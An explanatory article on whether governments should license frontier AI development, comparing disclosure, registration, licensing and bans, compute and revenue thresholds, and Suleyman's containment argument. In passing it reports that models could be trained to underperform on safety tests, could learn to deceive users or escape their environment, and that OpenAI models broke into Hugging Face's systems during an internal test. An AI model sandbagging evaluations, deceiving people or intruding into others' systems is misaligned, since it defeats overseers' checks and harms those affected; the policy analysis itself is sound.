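# Government authority over who may design, develop and deploy powerful AI, and whether regulators can keep pace

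## What it means for a government to decide who may build AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models, and no US statute requires them to get government permission before training or releasing one. Some politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies think governments should decide whether a company may do so. Most of them have in mind a licence, a permission without which an activity is unlawful. A public authority can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Licensing is one of several powers a government could use, and the frontier AI laws that US states have passed so far rely on weaker ones.

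### How a company makes a frontier model

Researchers first design the model, choosing its structure, its size, the data it will learn from and the amount of computation to use. The company then needs hardware. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes clusters of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and many rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

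A model's weights are random at the start of training, and the model can do nothing useful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, explains weights as the numbers that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons, and so determine what output a given input produces. To train a language model, a program gives it some text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more probable. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. After training, the model's abilities are stored in its weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

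Training can take several months, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), and developers commonly save copies of the model partway through to check its progress. After the main run, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust its behaviour, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests. The model then undergoes evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do, and outside experts try to make it misbehave. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*.

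A model can have effects before any customer sees it. Staff use it inside the company, paid testers try it, and anyone who stole the weights then would have the whole model. Anderljung and colleagues add that a company may never release a model widely and may instead sell what the model helps it invent.

Many companies release a model as a service. Users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse and shut off access. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the developer cannot get the copies back. A developer can also lose control of the weights unintentionally. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

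Few companies can afford to develop frontier models, which require many scarce chips, the electricity to run them and staff with rare skills. OpenAI got much of its capital and supercomputing from Microsoft, which announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. Adapting a finished model costs far less. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent under $600 tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that such imitations fall short of the original. This gap in cost is one reason to regulate models before release, when officials have only a few companies and some very large data centres to watch.

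### The powers a state can take

Suppose a company called Marlpit has rented a cluster of chips. It plans to train a model called M1 over four months and release it in the spring. What a government official can do about M1 depends on the power the legislature has given her office.

The weakest such power is mandatory disclosure, which requires a company to publish specified information or give it to the state. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act are examples. According to CSIS, they require developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework describing the severe harms their models could cause and the measures they take against them. Under such a law, the official could penalise Marlpit for publishing nothing, but she could not hold M1 back on the grounds that the framework was poor.

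Registration puts a company or a model on an official list. Lawmakers often apply such duties to training runs above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Marlpit would file a form before a run of that size, and the official would learn that the company exists, where its chips are and when training starts. She would have to accept the form if it was complete.

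A state can also test models without having a veto over them. CAISI, the US government centre that tests frontier models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Suppose the official's team gets M1 for a month and finds that it can break into hospital networks. She can warn Marlpit and the hospitals. Marlpit may still release M1 on the planned day, though its customers and lawyers might object.

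A power to block lets an authority forbid a release, and a power to recall lets it order a model off the market afterwards. Marlpit can release M1 unless the official acts, so she has to find the problem in time and, in most democracies, be ready to defend her reasons in court. A recall works if M1 runs on Marlpit's own servers, because the company can switch it off. If M1 is an open-weight model, the order stops Marlpit from distributing it, but copies remain on other people's machines. Regulators hold blocking powers even over activities that need no permit. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bar people from serving as directors of public companies.

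Under a licence, by contrast, Marlpit may not act until the official agrees. She could require it to guard the weights against theft and to evaluate M1 at intervals during training, and she could withdraw the licence if it did neither. Airlines, power stations, drug manufacturers and banks all work under this kind of permission. The licence may belong to the company, as a bank's does, or cover one activity. Pre-release approval is a narrower rule that bars a company from releasing a given model until an authority has cleared it. A government could combine the two by requiring Marlpit to hold a licence to train large models and to get separate approval to release M1.

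State ownership goes further: the government owns the company or trains the models itself. The official in effect becomes Marlpit's manager. She decides whether M1 is worth making and can cancel the project without a legal finding against it. Some other body would have to check her judgement, because the regulator and the developer would answer to the same government.

Prohibition, the strictest option, makes an activity unlawful for everyone. No official can permit Marlpit to train M1, however careful the company is. An official's job is to find and stop forbidden training runs. A ban can cover a single use of AI or every model above a certain level of capability.

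Licensing is easy to confuse with registration and with certification, in which an assessor, often a private one, attests that a product or company meets a standard. One difference is what Marlpit may lawfully do if nobody ever answers its application. Under registration, it can go ahead once it has filed the form. Under voluntary certification, it can go ahead without the certificate. Under a licence, it has to wait. The official names don't reliably show which system applies. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special "certification" before anyone may test them, which makes the certificate a licence in the sense used here. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to "register", but it also subjects them to security risk assessments, handling rules and inspections.

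Ranking these powers by legal force can also mislead readers about their effect. An office that approves every licence application controls little more than a registry does. And a company may fear an official so much that it asks her permission before every release, though no law requires it to, which amounts to de facto licensing.

### The licensing idea from 2023 to 2026

The proposal to license AI developers reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Its chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by complaining that technology had too often outpaced regulation (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman's written statement asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. In the hearing he spoke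 instead of "licensing and testing requirements", according to BigDATAwire (2023), which reported that some AI experts applauded and others were disdainful. He also proposed that a US or global agency issue the licences (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Dropping the option of registration mattered because a register would have left OpenAI free to release its next model on its own judgement, whereas licensing would have required it to get permission first.

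In July Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest early treatment of the idea. The 24 authors came from universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They based their argument on three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly between developers. A licence lets a regulator step in before a violation, while fines and other penalties come after one. They compared a licence to deploy a model with the rule that a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. They thought a deployment licence alone might not be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release, and suggested adding a development licence.

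The paper argued that licensing suited only the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It called for agreed safety standards and expert staff to be in place first. Without such staff, it warned, regulators would depend on the companies for information, which invites regulatory capture, where a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it oversees. It also warned that regulation could strengthen the companies already in the lead, a concern that is relevant when the head of one of those companies asks for licensing.

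On 8 September 2023 Senator Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley announced a one-page framework for legislation, which Blumenthal's office published. Companies would register with an independent oversight body, and their licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators' plan was broader than that of Anderljung and colleagues. It covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which was already on the market, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The page does not set out the grounds for refusing a licence, which are perhaps the most important thing to know about one. Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

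Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, also called for government licences in the same month, as part of a plan for the "containment" of AI. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he credited the safety of modern aircraft to "an extremely strict licensing regime". He suggested that governments might limit who develops the most powerful AI, and he wanted an outright ban on its use in some settings, such as election campaigns. He saw no real harm from AI at that stage, but argued that it would be better to act too early and slow some innovation than to act late.

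In January 2024 Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, described how such a scheme might work, with one licence for Microsoft's data centres, another for OpenAI to train a model in them and a third to deploy it. Support for the idea was then near its peak. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the state laws that followed mainly required disclosure. Altman also changed his position. In May 2025, when senators asked how requiring prior government approval of models would affect the American position in a global AI race, he called it "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 appearance, when lawmakers were most concerned with safety.

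As of December 2026, the United States has no federal licensing law for AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, sets up a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order says the scheme must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The administration nonetheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, and Illinois also requires third-party evaluation. According to a CSIS comparison, the European Union's AI Act covers more models and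 more kinds of harm than any of these state laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft bill that would let the federal government block releases. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That month, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged a consensus on federal regulation almost unimaginable before the end of the year.

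## What a licence would cover

A licensing law has to specify what needs a licence. For Marlpit and its model M1, the law could require permission to run the company, operate the chips, train the model, release it or use it for a particular purpose. The choice determines what officials have to watch, how early they can act and which projects they will probably miss.

### Five things a permission can attach to

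A company licence would let the official supervise Marlpit as a whole, including how it vets its staff and guards its research. She would need to know which companies are big enough to require a licence, which she could learn largely from their accounts and spending plans. She could act whether or not a release was due. But a small company could build something dangerous without ever reaching the size at which the law applies.

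A chip licence applies to whoever runs the data centre, which in Marlpit's case is the cloud company it rents from. The official would check the hardware and the identity of the customers, and she could stop a project before or during training by cutting off its computation. But she would learn little from records of computation about what a customer was training, and a small model needs too few chips for her to notice.

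Marlpit would apply for a training licence before starting work on M1. It would describe the size of the training run, the evaluations it plans and how it would protect the weights. The official could refuse before there were any weights to steal. But she would have to judge forecasts, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and she would miss any run too small to need a licence.

If approval applies to the finished model, she can test M1 itself, but Marlpit's staff may have been using it for months by then. Her results can also go out of date, because a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it and on how much computation it gets while answering. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites earlier research that makes this point against relying on model-level rules alone.

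If a licence covered a use, the hospital that wants M1 to read scans or the bank that wants it to assess loans would need one. The official would have to watch thousands of organisations and act when one of them started using the model. Wang argues that the organisation should have the final say over each important action, because it knows the circumstances and answers for the result. Wang still accepts strong controls on developers where a model has dangerous capabilities.

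Users can do little about a fault that arose in training. If M1 had learned to deceive people, the hospital probably couldn't tell. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise this objection to use-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They also think such rules can burden far more people. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

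The EU's AI Act combines the approaches, regulating AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The National Law Review reported that in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, until December 2027 but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

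### Compute thresholds

A law that licenses training runs needs some way to separate M1 from the many small models that students and businesses train. Most proposals use a compute threshold. A common rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a language model:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. To predict one token, the computer uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the rule then counts only those weights.

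Suppose M1 has 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and Marlpit trains it on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The run takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training a smaller model, M2, with 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

M1 is well above the EU's main threshold and M2 is just below it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it could significantly affect the European market, public safety or society. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps to identify general-purpose models,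 whose developers have lighter duties. M2 would be in that group.

These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's S.B. 53 is also in force. Its text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. M1 exceeds the California threshold too, but neither law requires Marlpit to get permission before training or releasing it.

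A compute threshold is attractive because Marlpit can work out before training whether the law will apply. But it is hard to define which computation counts. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that later training, such as reinforcement learning, took up 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training computation. If the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for M2 covers only the initial run, adding the later training brings the total to between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10²⁵, at or over the EU threshold. A law must also settle whether to count failed runs that Marlpit restarts, or the computation that produces artificial training data. Companies could exploit a loose definition to keep a model just below the threshold.

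More seriously, the amount of computation used to train a model may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan knew of no research showing that models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP were particularly likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such models also do better when they use more computation to answer a question, and that computation does not count as training. Developers can also set hundreds of small models to work together.

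A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because ordinary models pass it as computation gets cheaper. The EU's figure dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

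Such errors would have worse consequences under a licensing law than under the present ones. The developer of a harmless model above the EU threshold now faces paperwork and perhaps a dispute with the Commission. If the same threshold triggered a licence requirement, the developer would have to stop and wait for approval.

### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should apply to large developers, whichever models they make. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring and defence against new attacks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory,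 but they supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

A company-based rule avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Marlpit might fine-tune M1 every week, connect it to other software and combine it with M2. If the rule applied to models, someone would have to decide when these changes add up to a model that needs fresh approval. Marlpit could instead report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in its systems, and separately on major decisions. A company-based rule could also cover risks outside any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

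Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that applying the law to any model with dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason to avoid looking for those capabilities. They also note that many such capabilities would emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

One objection is that Marlpit could split itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Courts and bank regulators can already treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, such a split would be easy to spot. A harder problem is that cheaper models, well behind the frontier, may become dangerous. The two authors concede they have no very good answer. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and think strict limits on who may possess such models could threaten personal liberty.

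They don't settle what large developers should have to do, but they mention possibilities from disclosure to the close supervision that nuclear plants receive. If a licence covered the whole company, withdrawing it over M1 would also stop Marlpit's harmless work, so an official might hesitate to withdraw it.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A training licence would apply to training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and applicants would need detailed plans for reducing risk and shutting systems down. A compute licence would apply to cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. An application licence would apply to developers who modify a licensed model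 or build products on it, with automatic approval when the result is not significantly more capable. ControlAI's version for the United States would also require these developers to declare the purpose and sector of each application.

Marlpit would need the first licence for M1, and its cloud company would need the second. The data-centre threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second is low enough that roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can reach it. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than three years. The second licence would therefore catch attempts to spread a large run over several modest sites, but it would also cover many data centres that could never train a frontier model by themselves. S. 5616, a bill in the previous U.S. Congress, set its data-centre threshold a thousand times higher, at 10²⁰ operations per second. A data centre of that size could in theory perform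 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, even if they were trained with too little computation to need a licence. The bans would cover AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI without a safety case (a documented argument that it is safe enough). They would also cover AI systems that improve other AI systems, which would outlaw work that leading companies already do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Bans on small models would be difficult to enforce, because their developers would not have to apply to anyone before training.

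### Chips that need a licence

Engineers could build licence checks into the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. These processors could communicate securely to add up the computation in a training run across thousands of chips. If the total exceeded a threshold, the chips would continue only if they held an unexpired licence.

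The second processor might need new firmware every three months, for example, and would block the chip if the owner failed to install it. This would let the authorities change the rules for chips they had already allowed companies to buy. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip's circuits. Under the proposal, the owner, a government or a group of governments could control the rules.

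This could enforce a training licence without relying on Marlpit's own reports. It is still a proposal, and early versions might be less secure. Petrie and colleagues warn that the system could govern only the frontier of AI, where developers need large numbers of advanced chips. Counting operations is also much easier than judging what they produce. The chips could run an automated test during training and stop if M1 scored too high, but a model could be trained to do badly on such tests, which Petrie and colleagues regard as a very difficult and unsolved problem.

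### Cost and revenue tests in Congress

Two bills introduced in the US House in July 2026 use dollar thresholds to define whom they cover. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. It would apply to a company that operates a system and offers it to third parties, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computation to develop, at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Few companies would meet the revenue test, according to a comment in TechTarget. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in committee in late November.

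Unlike a fixed number of operations, a cost test allows more computation below the threshold as prices fall. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Training M1 would take about 83 million chip-hours and cost $167 million, so the bill would cover it. If the price dropped to $1, an identical run would cost $83 million and fall below the threshold. The test therefore avoids covering more and more ordinary models, but it also exempts increasingly powerful ones. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, so the department could correct for this.

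The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with tests of company size. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. "Very large" developers, who have further duties, must meet thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Officials would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Congress would have to pass another law to lower them if small models turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

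### Three hard cases

These schemes have difficulty handling models that only their developer uses, small models trained on the outputs of large ones, and modified open-weight models. The table shows how each kind of licence would treat them.

| Licence for | Model used only inside its developer | Small model trained on a large one's outputs | Modified open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Applies if the developer is large enough | Applies to large developers only | Misses small firms and individuals |
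| Chips | Applies to the training, but reveals little about later use | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| Training run | Applies before training starts | Misses it unless the law counts the large model's computation | Misses most modifications |
| Finished model | Misses it if the duty begins at release | Applies only if small models need approval | Applies to the original, but to new versions only if they need approval too |
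| Use | Applies if the law covers internal use, but officials may not know of it | Applies to regulated uses | Applies to regulated uses, but secret users can evade it |

Suppose Marlpit never releases M1 but uses it to write code and plan experiments. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give internal models more access and fewer safeguards than public ones. Under S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and must review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively" or gives officials a way to verify the summaries. New York also requires large developers to register, but the register does not show what models they have.

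The position in the EU is less clear. The European Commission considers that a company has placed a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes essential to a product or service it sells. M1 might count as placed on the market if it helped to run Marlpit's public chatbot. Research use is harder to classify, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out legal arguments on both sides.

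In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI later found that a research model it had used only internally "had the broadest confirmed role" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The AI Kill Switch Act followed two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but Broadband Breakfast pointed out that its definitions exclude unreleased systems and incidents during structured testing. The revenue tests in S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act have a similar gap. A company that spent billions of dollars on internal models and sold nothing would not be a large developer under either, but it would be under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

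Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. Suppose M1 generates 10¹² tokens of worked answers, and someone trains a model with 10¹⁰ parameters on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of thumb, which is below even the EU's figure for general-purpose models. Generating the answers takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Including M1's own training would bring the total above 10²⁶. The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify whether the large model's computation counts towards the small model's total.

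A company licence would cover the small model if Marlpit made it, but probably not if a start-up made it using paid access to M1. Such copies may be weaker than the original, as the early imitations of ChatGPT were, but small models can catch up quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. California's legislature acknowledged in S.B. 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

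Suppose instead that Marlpit publishes M1's weights and a stranger trains the model on 10⁸ more tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For M1 that threshold is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 60,000 times what the stranger used. Someone who cannot know or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk can use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, but the stranger is far below that too. Even above the threshold, the duties would cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The rule spares the many businesses that adapt models harmlessly, but it treats the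 size of a change as the measure of its importance.

ControlAI's application licence would cover the stranger in principle. But removing refusals may add no new capability, so the change might qualify for automatic approval, and a person with bad intentions could decide not to apply. The FRONTIER Act puts the duty on the original developer. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so Marlpit might have to assess M1 again before releasing its weights.

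## Containment, and the claim that only regulated technology is acceptable

Mustafa Suleyman sees licences as one part of a larger plan to keep powerful technology under control. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". If a powerful technology is to be contained, it may follow that only its regulated development is acceptable, depending on what "regulated" means.

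### What Suleyman means by containment

Suleyman thinks almost every important technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely, and that its inventors soon lose control of it. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted to play music on it. Suleyman's proposed remedy is containment, which applies at every stage of development and deployment and sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading at all. In Marlpit's case, someone would have to be able to halt the training of M1, limit who uses it and withdraw it after release.

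That someone need not be a government. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, describes containment as interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms. He generally means guardrails strong enough, in theory, to stop a runaway catastrophe. He thinks rogue malware or pathogens might need to be sealed in a box, but he warns against picturing containment that way in general.

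The book ends with ten steps towards containment:

1. a very large research programme on technical safety
2. audits of what AI models can do
3. the use of choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to buy time
4. critics who help to build the technology
5. companies with aims beyond profit
6. governments that build technology as well as regulate it
7. international treaties
8. a culture of admitting failures
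9. a public movement that demands controls
10. coherence among the other nine

As part of the sixth step, Suleyman wants governments to move towards licensing AI developers, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. He suggested to Fortune (2023) that letting an AI update its own code should perhaps be a licensed activity, like handling anthrax or nuclear materials.

### Which technologies can be contained

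Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain. The table applies them to AI, nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the answers are his, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Question | AI | Nuclear weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have many uses? | Almost unlimited | One | A few |
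| Is it digital or physical? | Models are digital, but training needs chips | Physical | Physical |
| Are cost and complexity falling? | Quickly | Slowly, if at all | They were already low |
| Are there good alternatives? | Narrower AI, for some tasks | None that deter an enemy as well | Yes, for most uses |
| Can a small group do outsize harm? | Possibly, for example by cyberattack | Yes, if it could get a weapon | No, the harm builds up from many users |
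| Can it operate without people? | Increasingly | No | No |
| Does it give a country a strategic advantage? | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Does it favour attack or defence? | Disputed | Attack, though states hold them to deter | Neither |
| Are the materials or skills scarce? | Chips and experts are scarce, but anyone can copy a finished model | Yes, especially the nuclear fuel | No |

CFCs were the easiest of the three to contain because manufacturers had substitutes and no country became militarily weaker by giving them up. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase them out.

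Containment has been less successful with nuclear weapons. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), Suleyman said that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the usual figure of nine. That is still a small number after more than seventy years, largely because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But containment did little to restrain the states that already had the weapons, and there were about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

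Governments banned CFCs and kept nuclear weapons for themselves, so neither example involves licensing private companies. The aircraft industry, Suleyman's favourite example, does work under licences, but the licences are meant to make aircraft safe, and aircraft have spread all over the world. The answers to most of his questions are unfavourable for AI. The main exception is the scarcity of advanced chips and of people who know how to use them, and a licensing scheme would depend heavily on that scarcity.

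### Three readings of the claim

The claim that development must be regulated to be acceptable applies only to technologies that need containing, and it doesn't specify which ones do. Someone who thinks M1 is harmless can therefore accept the claim and still oppose requiring a licence for M1.

The claim may be true by definition. If "regulated" only means "under someone's control", then nobody can limit or stop unregulated development, and the technology is uncontained. This needs no evidence, but it doesn't support a licensing law, because the control could come from elsewhere. Marlpit's engineers might build a reliable off switch, or chip makers might refuse to sell to reckless customers.

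The claim may instead be a demand that governments forbid unlicensed development. This demand assumes that the benefits of containment outweigh its harms and that no weaker government power would achieve it. Suppose a university trains a model as capable as M1 without a licence, but with better security than Marlpit's. Its work would still be unacceptable. A supporter could reply that officials can't tell careful developers from reckless ones without checking, and that the people at risk never agreed to trust the university. This reply is part of the general case for requiring government permission, which needs to be examined separately.

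The claim that only regulated technology is acceptable doesn't imply that regulation will contain a technology. Pilots need a licence to fly, for example, but licensed pilots still crash. Suleyman denies that regulation will achieve containment by itself, writing that "regulation alone is not enough". He argues that it doesn't stop determined criminals or prevent accidents, offers no substitute for the profits to be made, and leaves countries with strong strategic reasons to press ahead. He also thinks that regulators prepare for dangers they can anticipate, which works poorly for a technology whose abilities surprise its makers.

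People can switch between these readings without noticing. The definition is hard to deny, and a speaker whose audience agrees to it may then argue as if they had also accepted a ban on unlicensed development. The definition gives no reason to accept that demand, which is the only reading worth arguing about.

### From "must be possible" to a programme

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is called "Containment Is Not Possible", and the last two are "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". Suleyman says that containment looks impossible, given the incentives that drive technology forward, but that for everyone's sake it must be possible. This doesn't follow logically, since a patient may need a cure for a disease that has none.

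The step makes more sense as advice about how to act under uncertainty. A programme with a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a disaster is worth pursuing if its downsides amount to less than a twentieth of the harm the disaster would do. But the urgency of the problem is then not enough to justify the programme. Suleyman also needs some estimate of the chance of success and of the downsides, including useful research that never happens and the danger of giving a few institutions so much power, and he has to show that the same effort would not do more good elsewhere.

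Suleyman also uses "containment" in a stronger and a weaker sense. The stronger is the ability to stop any technology at any stage, which looks impossible. Governments build the weaker kind all the time, in the form of guardrails that slow a technology down and make misuse harder, and much of his programme aims at this. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he granted that people would use open-weight models to get round his proposed ban on AI in election campaigns, and said he aimed to make such use a little more difficult and perhaps more taboo. That is a reasonable goal, but it is much less than the power to stop a technology.

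In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs review the book and find the case that containment is impossible compelling, but many of the proposals naive. Suleyman compares the safety research he wants to the Apollo programme. They reply that landing on the Moon was a daunting engineering problem, whereas international AI safety is closer to ending poverty, where people disagree about the goal as well as the method. They also doubt that any existing nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI projects around the world.

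When Wiblin asked Suleyman whether his company's enormous training runs were speeding up a race he wanted to slow, Suleyman answered that the models would be no less likely to appear if he stayed out. Every other developer can say the same. If they are all right, none of them has much reason to stop alone, and only a rule that binds all of them could change the outcome. This argument supports compulsory licensing better than the assertion that containment must be possible, though it doesn't prove that such a rule would work.

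### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom argues that some technologies can't safely be left unregulated. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

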